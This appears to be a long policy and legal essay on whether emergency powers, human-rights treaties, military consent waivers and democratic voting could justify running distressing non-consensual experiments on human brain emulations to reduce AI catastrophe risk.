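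In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that officials don't need to act outside the law in an emergency, because legislatures and courts can design institutions that properly review their decisions. He objects to legal "black holes", where no law applies. He thinks "grey holes", where a procedure exists but is too weak to restrain anyone, are worse because the procedure makes the result look lawful. The Israeli office that handles complaints about Shin Bet interrogations looks like a grey hole.

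Dyzenhaus gives qualified approval to a British tribunal that hears appeals from foreigners whom the government wants to deport on security grounds. Security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf, although they generally can't discuss it with him. A similar tribunal for emulations could let an advocate examine the laboratory's confidential figures and ask whether ten runs would be enough. This would be a much better check than a public vote afterwards. But good procedure doesn't give the tribunal the right to overrule an emulation that had refused, so that right would need another source.

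In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take nearly the opposite view. They argue that in an emergency judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive, which has better information and can act faster. They treat security and liberty as goods that a government must trade against each other, and see no reason to think that judges would balance them better. They also consider the objection that a frightened majority will sacrifice a minority's interests for its own safety, and reply that majorities do this in normal times too and that emergencies don't clearly make it worse.

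That reply is some comfort to a minority whose members can vote, find allies and publish their complaints, but emulations might lack all of these protections even in normal times. A minister also has little reason to balance security and liberty sensibly when her voters would get all the security and lose none of the liberty. Even if she knew more than anyone else about the danger, her knowledge would support her competence but not her standing to decide about this emulation.

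### A year under Ackerman's rules

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed limits on emergency powers after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then continue the emergency for two months by a simple majority. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. A fairly small minority could therefore end a long emergency by voting against an extension.

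Suppose a president declares an AI emergency and the laboratory begins the 1,000 runs the same day, at human speed and one at a time. The legislature has a single chamber of 100 members, and a two-month extension lasts 60 days.

| Period | Votes needed | Votes that can block it | Runs finished by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–14 | None | None can | 33 |
| Days 15–74 | 51 | 50 | 177 |
| Days 75–134 | 60 | 41 | 321 |
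| Days 135–194 | 70 | 31 | 465 |
| Days 195–365 | 80, at each of three votes | 21 | 876 |

At this pace the last run would end almost fourteen months after the first. From the seventh month, 21 members could stop more than half of the experiment. That power would protect the later runs, but not the first 465.

The legislature would have time to intervene only if the emulations ran slowly enough. If the laboratory ran all 1,000 emulations at once at 1,000 times human speed, the experiment would take 36 seconds. The president could declare the emergency and the laboratory could finish the experiment before the legislature could convene.

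The obvious fix is to limit emergency authorizations by the number of runs instead of days. The president alone could authorize none, a simple majority of the legislature could authorize ten, and each larger batch would need a larger majority. The legislature would then have to vote before each batch, however fast the computer was, and it would see the results of the first ten runs before deciding whether another hundred were needed.

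The 80% threshold is not much of an obstacle while people are frightened, because the minority may not use its veto. Three days after the September 11 attacks, the US Senate authorized military force by 98 votes to none and the House by 420 to one. Ackerman's scheme works best if fear fades with time after an attack, but fear of AI might grow, because it doesn't come from one event and each new generation of systems is more capable than the last. The 21 members would also have to keep voting against their frightened constituents for the sake of emulations who can't vote for them.

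### Who may declare an AI emergency

On 2 December 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. The declaration changed no law. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

That law is almost the opposite of Ackerman's scheme. A president can continue an emergency by giving notice each year, without a vote. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979, after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, was still in force more than 45 years later. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026), the legal scholars Joshua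 Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many American emergency powers now give the executive almost unlimited discretion.

An emergency declaration would let the president use only the emergency powers that Congress has already written into other laws. It is hard to think of one that would cover tormenting research subjects, so Congress would have to add it.

Sanders wanted to use the emergency differently. His bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it has been stuck in a Senate committee since September. He conceded that experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Other recent proposals are also about controlling AI. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses plans in California and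 Congress to shut down AI systems in an emergency. None of these plans had become law by 23 November.

A power to switch off a dangerous AI is far easier to defend than a power to hurt an emulation that threatens nobody. However, a government that already had the first power might find it easier to obtain the second. Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fears of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

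### An emergency that lasts for years

The Roman six-month limit on dictatorships makes sense only if most dangers pass. If a government suspended the protection of emulations for as long as advanced AI posed any risk, the suspension might in effect be permanent.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. In an interview a few days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel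 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

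These views only partly conflict, since Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate the risk of a takeover. Slow adoption by hospitals and offices wouldn't protect anyone from the danger Christiano describes, an AI that became uncontrollable while still inside a data centre. But Christiano's estimate is one expert's judgment about something that has never happened, and a government looking for permission could always choose the expert with the highest estimate.

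A government can't wait for all the experts to agree before it acts, but neither view here does much to justify the experiment. If Christiano is right about the timing, human emulations will almost certainly arrive too late to help. If the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe hold, legislators probably have time to debate the question through the ordinary process, and the second premise is false.

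The remaining possibility is the scenario from the 2026 memo, in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. The moratorium would also give legislators time to decide what anyone may do to an emulation. If the moratorium later began to collapse, the government could face a real and sudden emergency, but it could hardly blame the lack of rules on the speed of events if it had left the question undecided for years.

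### Slower development as an alternative

Even in a real emergency, harming someone who threatens nobody should be a last resort, and the most obvious alternative is to develop dangerous AI more slowly.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for both the second premise and this alternative in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He adds that governments are often slow for good reason, because their powers are so grave.

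His remedy is nevertheless ordinary legislation. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether because he thinks that would be infeasible and undesirable. Christiano would go further in one respect, by having the leading companies stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now".

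If the risk over the next year is about 10%, a slowdown that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the laboratory promises from its 1,000 runs. Christiano evidently expects caution to lower it by more, because he told Patel that the risk would be significantly above 10% if companies went ahead at full speed.

The laboratory could reply that the government should do both, since the experiment would reduce whatever risk was left. I think this is a good reply once slowing down has achieved all it can. Until then, the government could get the next 0.1-point reduction by delaying a little longer. Patients waiting for a cure that AI might find have a serious complaint against any slowdown; Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But most of the harm from delay falls on the population that the slowdown protects, and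 delaying a cure, though bad, isn't the same as tormenting someone.

Perhaps nobody can slow AI down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, and Christiano himself thinks development is unlikely to slow soon, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. The reason matters a great deal. A government may really be unable to slow the world down by itself if its foreign rivals would race ahead whatever it did. But if it could restrain its own companies and would rather not, it has helped to create the emergency and can't honestly claim that it has to hurt emulations to get out of it.

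People in the industry are poorly placed to decide which of these is true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. We should be at least as suspicious if a company told the government that slowing down was impossible and that experiments on emulations were therefore necessary. Ordinary law also includes state law. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that if Congress doesn't act, the states have an opening to protect their citizens, and perhaps a moral duty to do so. An American government couldn't say that ordinary law had failed if neither Congress nor the states had tried it.

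## Legal limits on government experiments in an emergency

Even if a legislature suspended the protection of research subjects in a real emergency, by whatever majority Ackerman would require, the experiment could still be illegal. Most countries have joined treaties that limit what their emergency laws can allow, and some of these treaties forbid experiments without consent however bad the emergency is. But the treaties were written with humans in mind, so they may not cover the emulated subjects in the 1,000 runs.

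### Rights that no emergency suspends

Derogation is a state's suspension of some of its duties under a treaty while an emergency lasts. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which more than 170 states have joined, permits it under Article 4. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation", and the government must officially proclaim it. Each measure must be strictly required by the situation and consistent with the state's other duties under international law. It also must not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. (Nobody in 1966 thought to add the material that a person's mind runs on.)

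*General Comment 29* (2001) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets these conditions. Not every catastrophe qualifies. The Committee thinks that after a natural disaster or a major industrial accident, governments can usually manage with the limits on movement and assembly that the Covenant already allows.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would threaten the life of the nation, but a government might struggle to show that the danger was close enough. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights, applying a similar treaty, accepted that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. It still ruled against the British government, which had locked up foreign terrorism suspects without trial but not British ones. The court held that the government could not put the whole burden on one group when the threat came from both. Emulations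 would bear the whole burden of the 1,000 runs even though they were no part of the threat.

However, Article 4 also lists rights that no state may suspend, even when these conditions are met. Lawyers call these rights non-derogable. They include the rights in Article 7, which forbids torture and cruel treatment and adds that "no one shall be subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". A government therefore may not suspend the requirement of consent to such experiments, even to save the life of the nation.

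Some non-derogable rights still have limits. The article on religious freedom, for example, lets states restrict religious practices. Article 7 has no limitation clause, so the laboratory can't ask a court to weigh a subject's refusal against 8 million expected deaths.

According to the Committee, some rights are on the list because suspending them could never be necessary. For example, no country's survival depends on jailing people who can't pay their debts. Article 7 is there partly because international law treats its ban as peremptory, meaning that no state may set it aside. The ban on forced experiments would therefore still apply even if the laboratory could prove that its experiment would work.

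The Covenant is weaker in practice. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, but declared that American courts could not apply these articles directly. The Committee can criticize a state but cannot stop an experiment. The International Law Association reports that states take emergency measures whether or not they formally declare an emergency or notify anyone, so a government might approve the experiment without admitting that it had suspended a right.

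### The Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, reaches a similar result differently. Article 26 lets states restrict the convention's rights by law when this is necessary for public safety, crime prevention, public health or the rights of others. But states may not restrict eight of the articles for any of these reasons, and two of those eight protect research subjects.

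Article 16 allows research on a person only if no comparably effective alternative exists and the risks are not disproportionate to the benefits. An independent review must approve the project. The subject must consent expressly and specifically, and may withdraw at any time. Article 17 covers people who can't consent. If the research won't benefit them directly, it may impose only minimal risk and burden, and it may not go ahead if they object. So if a run objected in its sixth hour of distress, the laboratory could not lawfully continue by declaring it no longer competent to refuse.

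Article 5, the convention's general rule on consent to medical treatment, is not one of the eight articles that states may not restrict. A state could therefore compel people to be vaccinated in an epidemic if it had to, but it could not compel them to join a vaccine trial.

Only about 30 states have ratified the convention, and neither Germany nor the United Kingdom has signed it. It also applies only to biology and medicine, so a laboratory might argue that an experiment on software, done to make AI safer, is computer science and so falls outside the convention. That argument wouldn't work under the Covenant, which covers any "medical or scientific" experiment.

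### Whether "no one" includes an emulation

Whether emulations count as people under these treaties depends largely on what "no one" means in Article 7. If they do, no state that has joined either treaty may authorize the 1,000 runs after every emulation has refused. If they don't, the treaties protect Ruth until her brain is scanned and nobody afterwards.

On the narrow reading, "no one" means "no human being". The Covenant is a human rights treaty, and its preamble derives the rights from the dignity of the human person. Article 6 gives "every human being" the right to life, then adds that "no one" shall lose it arbitrarily. The two phrases must cover the same people, so "no one" seems to be short for "no human being". The Oviedo Convention similarly uses "human being", "everyone" and "person" as if they were interchangeable.

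The broad reading starts with the wording of Article 7, whose drafters could have written "human being" but didn't. Under international law, judges must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in light of its purpose. The purpose here is to stop researchers from using people who haven't agreed. An emulation that remembers its childhood and begs a technician to stop is someone in the ordinary sense of the word. It might even be a human being whose brain is software.

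A court today would probably choose the narrow reading, because judges would hesitate to extend a 1960s treaty to computer programs without a clear sign that governments wanted this. But if emulations can suffer as humans do, the broad reading fits the reason for the ban much better.

Article 16 of the Covenant, which is also non-derogable, gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, but an emulation would first have to show that "everyone" included it. Making emulations legal persons by statute would not be enough to bring them under Article 7's ban. A company is a legal person and can own property, but nobody thinks that Article 7 protects companies from experiments. A legislature would have to give emulations the rights of human beings. Idaho and Utah have instead denied legal personhood to AI altogether.

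### Soldiers and unapproved drugs

Governments have nevertheless claimed some power over consent. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Pentagon prepared to fight an army that had already used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraq's own Kurds. It wanted to give American troops two products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for the purpose. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that makes nerve-gas antidotes work better if a soldier takes it before an attack. The other was a vaccine against botulism. Federal law required consent for such products unless obtaining it was "not feasible", which until then had meant that the patient was unable to give it.

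In December the FDA issued a rule that let its commissioner declare consent not feasible in combat, and within three weeks it had granted waivers for both products. A soldier in Saudi Arabia sued under the name John Doe. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), decided after the war had ended. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "not feasible" could include "impracticable". The court also agreed that the safety of other troops and the success of the mission could outweigh a soldier's interest in refusing experimental treatment.

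The decision is narrow. Doe had challenged the rule as a whole, so a single constitutional use of it was enough to defeat his challenge, and the judges accepted that a later use might be unconstitutional. They also noted that the military could keep its waiver requests secret, so soldiers might not learn of them in time to sue.

The FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), which revoked the rule, concluded that troops had not received the information sheets the agency had required the military to provide. Some troops took the wrong amount of pyridostigmine or ignored the order to take it. Commanders decided to offer the vaccine on "a voluntary basis", which removed the reason for the waiver, but they still didn't routinely obtain informed consent. The FDA also learned that one military ethics board had recommended giving the vaccine only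 with consent, and that a different board had then approved giving it without consent. A laboratory that can choose its board can keep asking boards until one approves, just as it might keep asking an emulation until it consents.

### The president's waiver

In 1998 Congress transferred the power to waive a soldier's consent to an investigational drug from the FDA to the president. Under section 1107 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, only the president may grant a waiver, and only for a particular military operation. The president must determine in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security, and the defense secretary must notify Congress. The 1998 law also allowed a waiver if obtaining consent was not feasible or was against the soldier's best interests, and required the president to apply the FDA's criteria in those cases. Congress deleted both grounds in 2004.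 The remaining ground does not concern the soldier's welfare, and the statute sets no criteria for it, though a 1999 executive order directs the president to consider the FDA's.

A companion provision in the U.S. Code, section 1107a, covers products the FDA has authorized for emergency use without full approval. The FDA normally requires that people be told they may refuse such a product, and only the president may waive this requirement for troops. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Whether Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act Prohibits Entities* (2021), concluded that the provision concerns only what soldiers are told. But the lawmakers who negotiated the provision had described a right to refuse, and the Pentagon understood it that way too.

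No president is known to have used either power, though the question has come up several times:

- The military ran a compulsory anthrax vaccination programme without a waiver. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*, a federal judge ruled in 2004 that this was illegal without either informed consent or a presidential waiver.
- In 2005 the FDA authorized the same vaccine for emergency use, on the condition that the military punish nobody for refusing it.
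- In August 2021 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, told troops that he would seek the president's approval to make COVID-19 vaccines mandatory by mid-September, or as soon as the FDA licensed one, the Department of Defense reported. The FDA licensed one later that month. The Congressional Research Service notes that the mandate then covered only approved vaccines, so Austin didn't need a waiver.

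If emulations are persons in law, the laboratory can't rely on these powers to waive consent. They apply only to members of the armed forces, and Department of Defense instructions exclude even civilian staff who face the same danger. Enlisting the emulations wouldn't be enough, because the waivers are for drugs and vaccines that might protect the soldiers who take them. A RAND study posted on GulfLINK, a military website about the Gulf War, defended waiving consent on the understanding that the troops would be receiving treatment and would not be research subjects.

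The U.S. Code's *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects* bars the Defense Department from paying for experiments on "a human being" without consent. The secretary may waive this rule only for a medical product that the armed forces need, and only if the project may directly benefit the subject. An experiment that put an emulation through ten hours of distress and then deleted it would not meet the second condition.

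If emulations are not persons, the laboratory needs no presidential waiver. A version of section 1107 written for emulations would then be an improvement, since at least one named official would have to answer for the decision. But it would be harder to justify than the original, because the pills were supposed to make the soldiers in the Gulf safer, whereas the emulations would suffer entirely for other people.

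### The hijacked aircraft case

A German case about hijacked planes comes closer to the laboratory's argument, because the government wanted the power to kill innocent people to save others. In January 2003 an armed man stole a motor glider and circled over Frankfurt, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed safely, but the attacks of 11 September were still recent, and a law that took effect in 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it.

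The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable, which German courts take to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The judges held that shooting down innocent passengers to save other people would treat the passengers as mere objects. That holding still stands, although in 2012 the court relaxed a separate part of the ruling, on when the armed forces may use military weapons inside Germany.

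The judges rejected several arguments for the law. They held that passengers don't consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, and that calling them part of the weapon treats them as things. The passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, but the judges said this didn't matter because people's dignity doesn't depend on how long they have left to live. The minister could also be mistaken about what was happening on board and would have very little time to find out. The judges did accept that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, since they are responsible for the danger. But they struck down the power even for that case, because of the limits on using military weapons inside Germany.

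Many people find this hard to accept because the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, who have dignity too. The court replied that the state may protect them only by means that the constitution allows. Another objection is that the air force wouldn't be using the passengers for anything, since it would fire just as readily at a plane without them and would much prefer that they weren't aboard.

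The second objection is sound, but it weakens the laboratory's case, because the laboratory does need its subjects. If emulations have human dignity under the Basic Law, the 1,000 runs would violate it more clearly than shooting down the plane would. Parliament couldn't then amend the Basic Law to allow the runs, because the Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity.

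The laboratory's best hope is that the court didn't decide whether people might have a duty to give up their lives if this were the only way to save the political community from destruction. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be that kind of threat, although the judges said that a hijacked plane was not. But such a duty would presumably fall on members of the community, so a government could hardly claim that emulations owed it their lives if it had never treated them as citizens.

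If emulations are not persons in German law, their dignity doesn't limit the government. At most, they could have a legal status similar to that of animals, whose protection has been a state goal in the Basic Law since 2002. Lawmakers may weigh that goal against others, and preventing extinction would probably outweigh it.

In 2007 Germany's defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that despite the judgment he would order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if there were no other way to protect people. The public might have forgiven him, judging by the response to a film of Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, broadcast on German television in 2016. In it, a fighter pilot stands trial for shooting down an airliner with 164 people aboard to save 70,000 in a stadium. About 87% of the German viewers who voted chose to acquit the pilot.

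### A secret rule about consent

Soldiers and passengers could at least read these laws and challenge them in court. Research subjects couldn't read a 1953 US rule meant to protect them, because the Pentagon classified it as Top Secret. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, issued the rule on 26 February in a memorandum to the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force about using human volunteers in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. The memorandum was strict for its time. It repeated most of the Nuremberg Code, added that subjects must consent in writing before a witness, and required researchers to get approval from the civilian head of their service.

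President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to investigate research of this period. In its 1995 report, the Committee concluded that the Pentagon had communicated the rules poorly to those who were supposed to follow them. The Army submitted some research for approval, but the Committee found little sign that the rules governed research on troops at atomic bomb tests. The memorandum remained classified until 1975.

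The Committee also published a 1947 instruction that gave reasons for secrecy other than military security. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, wanted documents about human experiments kept secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing for chemical warfare. Researchers secretly gave him LSD. The 1953 rules required his informed consent, but he had no way of knowing about them, so he could hardly complain that the Army had broken them. He learned about the drug in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could not sue for damages, relying on the Feres doctrine, which generally prevents troops from suing the government over service-related injuries.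 The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Health Primer* (2021) notes that a presidential waiver of consent would not lift this bar on malpractice suits, although injured troops can seek compensation in other ways.

If emulations were legal persons, a secret rule like Wilson's would give each run a right to refuse, but no one would have to tell the run about that right, and the laboratory would control everything it could read. If they were not persons, a rule about human volunteers wouldn't apply to them, and secrecy could hide the whole experiment. The government might well want secrecy because results about controlling dangerous AI could help an enemy. Even the 1999 order on presidential waivers requires public notice only as far as classification allows. But a government can publish its rules for approving experiments and still keep the results secret. An outside advocate could then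 make sure that each run knew the rules before it began.

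## Democratic legitimacy when the subjects have no vote

Suppose a government wants the 1,000 runs, its country's law doesn't protect emulations, and it holds a referendum on the experiment. The laboratory publishes its figures, the campaign is fair, and 70% of voters say yes. Democracies treat a result like that as binding even on the people who voted no. But only humans voted, and every emulation the laboratory asked has refused.

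### Who should have been able to vote

Political theorists call the choice of who may vote the boundary problem. An election can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote in that election. Most countries decide by nationality, usually on the grounds that people who share a territory and a history tend to affect one another's interests. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that, if so, nationality is only a rough guide to what matters, and everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which is known as the all-affected principle. He gives the example of a government fishing quota, which binds only that country's fishermen but also affects fishermen elsewhere.

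The principle is hard to apply because the result of a vote determines whom it affects. If the referendum fails, the laboratory never starts the runs, so it seems that they need a vote only if it passes. We would have to know the result before drawing up the list of voters. Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which brings in the 1,000 runs and the eight billion people whom the catastrophe might kill. He admits that, taken seriously, this means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests international rules for compensating people whose interests a decision harms. A laboratory could compensate a run that went on to live for years, but not one that it had deleted.

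Emulated subjects could have a say even though their runs wouldn't exist on polling day. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to involve them. A familiar argument for this is that our choices change who is born, so no particular person ends up worse off. But a laboratory keeps making decisions after a run has started, when there is already somebody with a strong interest in whether it continues. The laboratory could also let the emulation vote before saving the state from which every run starts, just as it might ask for consent.

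The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which says that everyone whom a decision binds or coerces should have a say in it. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, used it to argue that a state may not close its borders on its own authority. Border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so both should help make the rules. His underlying concern is autonomy, which he thinks requires the mental capacity to make plans, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's wills. Coercion always damages that independence, even for a slave whose master leaves him plenty of choices. An emulation run in severe distress, in a world that the laboratory controls completely, would lose all three.

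Abizadeh counts direct force as well as threats as coercion, so the laboratory can coerce the run without ever telling it to do anything. Even if the laboratory is private, the government is involved too, because it allowed the experiment and its police would arrest anyone who broke in to free the run.

People whom the catastrophe would kill have a weaker claim to a vote under the all-subjected principle, because banning the experiment wouldn't coerce them. Those who live in the country making the decision could still claim a vote because its laws bind them in general, but foreigners at equal risk could not. López-Guerra (2005) argued in *Should Expatriates Vote?* that letting expatriates keep their votes conflicts with democratic ideals, and the principle explains why, since expatriates mostly live under another country's laws. A laboratory could abuse that reasoning to deny its emulations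 a vote by moving them to computers abroad shortly beforehand.

A narrower version of the principle counts someone as subject to the law only if the law gives them duties. Property has no legal duties, so a legislature could keep emulations out of the electorate by refusing to make them legal persons. This version can't be right, because it would let a government remove anyone's claim to vote by declaring them property. A stricter version also requires voters to be able to obey the law and to judge whether it deserves obedience. An emulation of an adult could do both, whereas the rivers that some countries have made legal persons can do neither.

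So if emulations have interests, as this report assumes, neither principle gives humans a good reason to vote on the experiment without them.

### Counting copies

If each run had a vote, the 1,000 runs would have about one vote in eight million, which would rarely change a result. But emulations could become common, and if the number of runs doubled 23 times, they would outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including control over taxes and property. Whoever owned the computers could also create voters. The laboratory could copy one unusually agreeable emulation until its copies won the vote, and the result would legally count as a majority of subjects being willing.

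Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if people can manufacture loyal voters in bulk, a democracy has to limit the manufacturing or change the rule that everyone gets one vote. They suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making the person who created the copies share a vote with them. That seems fair to someone who copied himself to win an election, but less fair to an emulation that a laboratory copied a thousand times without asking, since each copy would get a thousandth of a vote because of the laboratory's choice.

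Sharing a vote has the same flaw as sharing consent. If 1,000 runs in distress share a vote with 1,001 copies living comfortably elsewhere, the comfortable copies can outvote them on how to cast it.

A different remedy is to give more votes to those with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that makes each person's voting weight on a decision proportional to how much it affects her interests. To try it on the experiment, suppose that every human has 40 years left, that a deleted run would otherwise have lived for 40 subjective years, and that an hour of distress counts the same as an hour of lost life. The hours at stake are then:

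| If the catastrophe would kill | Humans (expected) | Runs that live on | Runs the laboratory deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.8 trillion | 10,000 | 351 million |
| A million people | 351 million | 10,000 | 351 million |

In the larger catastrophe, humans outweigh even the deleted runs by 8,000 to one. In the smaller one, both sides lose the same number of years, so the deleted runs outweigh the humans by their 10,000 hours of distress. But if everyone votes for their own interests, weighting the votes this way only shows which side has more at stake. The third premise of the argument from catastrophe already makes that comparison, and it was supposed to need someone's permission before anybody acted on it.

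Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which they may divide among decisions as they like. A run that expected to live for ten hours could use all of its power on this decision. The runs would still lose to eight billion people unless the average human used less than an eight-millionth of her voting power on it.

### What the public thinks so far

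Emulations would get votes only if humans agreed to it, and surveys suggest that this could take a long time. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report that they surveyed a census-matched sample of 1,099 American adults in late 2024. Of these, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% didn't, and 38% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021.

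People who support the ban would not necessarily protect emulations. Some may want it to protect AI from suffering and others to protect humans from AI, and the second group might well approve an experiment that promised to make AI safer. The survey also asked about AI in general, and people may feel differently about a copy of a particular person. The 66% figure also depends on how researchers find their respondents. It was 57% in a second sample of 1,510 people, whom Pauketat and colleagues recruited through the online platform Prolific. This group was more liberal and had more experience of AI, but showed less moral concern for it.

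Legal rights for sentient AI are less popular than bans. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a review of how prepared countries are for artificial sentience, cites an earlier round of the same survey in which 38% supported such rights.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 experts for forecasts, and about 50 of them answered each question on public attitudes. Their median guess was that, ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm and 30% would want them to have wider civil rights. The guesses varied a lot. But if they are roughly right and the first emulations can't vote, a referendum on whether laboratories may harm them could be close, and one on giving them the vote would fail badly.

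### Losing the vote

Suppose humans do give the runs a vote, and the runs lose by eight billion to 1,000. A larger required majority, like those Ackerman proposed for long emergencies, wouldn't help, because the runs would have too few votes to block anything. The laboratory could then say that it has the approval of everyone concerned, through a procedure that treated them all equally.

Abizadeh wouldn't accept this straight away, because he thinks people subject to power must be able to take part in decisions on terms that respect their freedom and equality. This rules out simple majority voting in which an entrenched majority imposes laws on an entrenched minority without giving reasons. But the laboratory has given serious reasons, so his condition doesn't clearly settle the matter.

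People should accept losing a vote partly because they might win the next one, and because those who outvote them on one question may need their support on another. These reasons don't apply to an emulated subject whose run lasts ten hours, because after losing its one vote it has no later election to take part in. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) argues that in an ideal world everybody might have a vote, but that democracy's own logic would still limit what they could vote on. A majority's power to delete the minority seems a good candidate for such a limit, since the losers could never take part again.

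Conscription is the best counterexample. Democracies have forced young men to fight in wars they may have voted against, and many died. Some of these men couldn't vote. During the Vietnam War, the United States could draft men at 18, while most states set the voting age at 21. Many Americans found this indefensible, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18. If a majority may send a 19-year-old to war, one could ask why it may not subject an emulation to ten hours of distress.

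I think conscription supports the laboratory's case less than it seems to. Soldiers usually belong to the community they protect, as would people whom a society might conscript for research in an epidemic. An army also wants its soldiers to come home unhurt, whereas the laboratory needs its subjects to suffer. Even in wartime, many democracies have accepted sincere refusals and let conscientious objectors do other work. People who think all conscription is wrong will reject the comparison. But someone who defends conscription without exemptions in a war for national survival would find it harder to explain why the laboratory may not carry out its 1,000 runs.

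### Guardians and commissioners

Animals and future people can't vote either, and governments have sometimes appointed officials to speak for them. *The Sentience Readiness Index* calls Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 the most concrete legislative precedent for governing on the basis of sentience. The act set up a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animals. The minister must reply to Parliament within three months. The committee can't stop the policy, and an experiment that takes 36 seconds could be over long before the minister has to reply.

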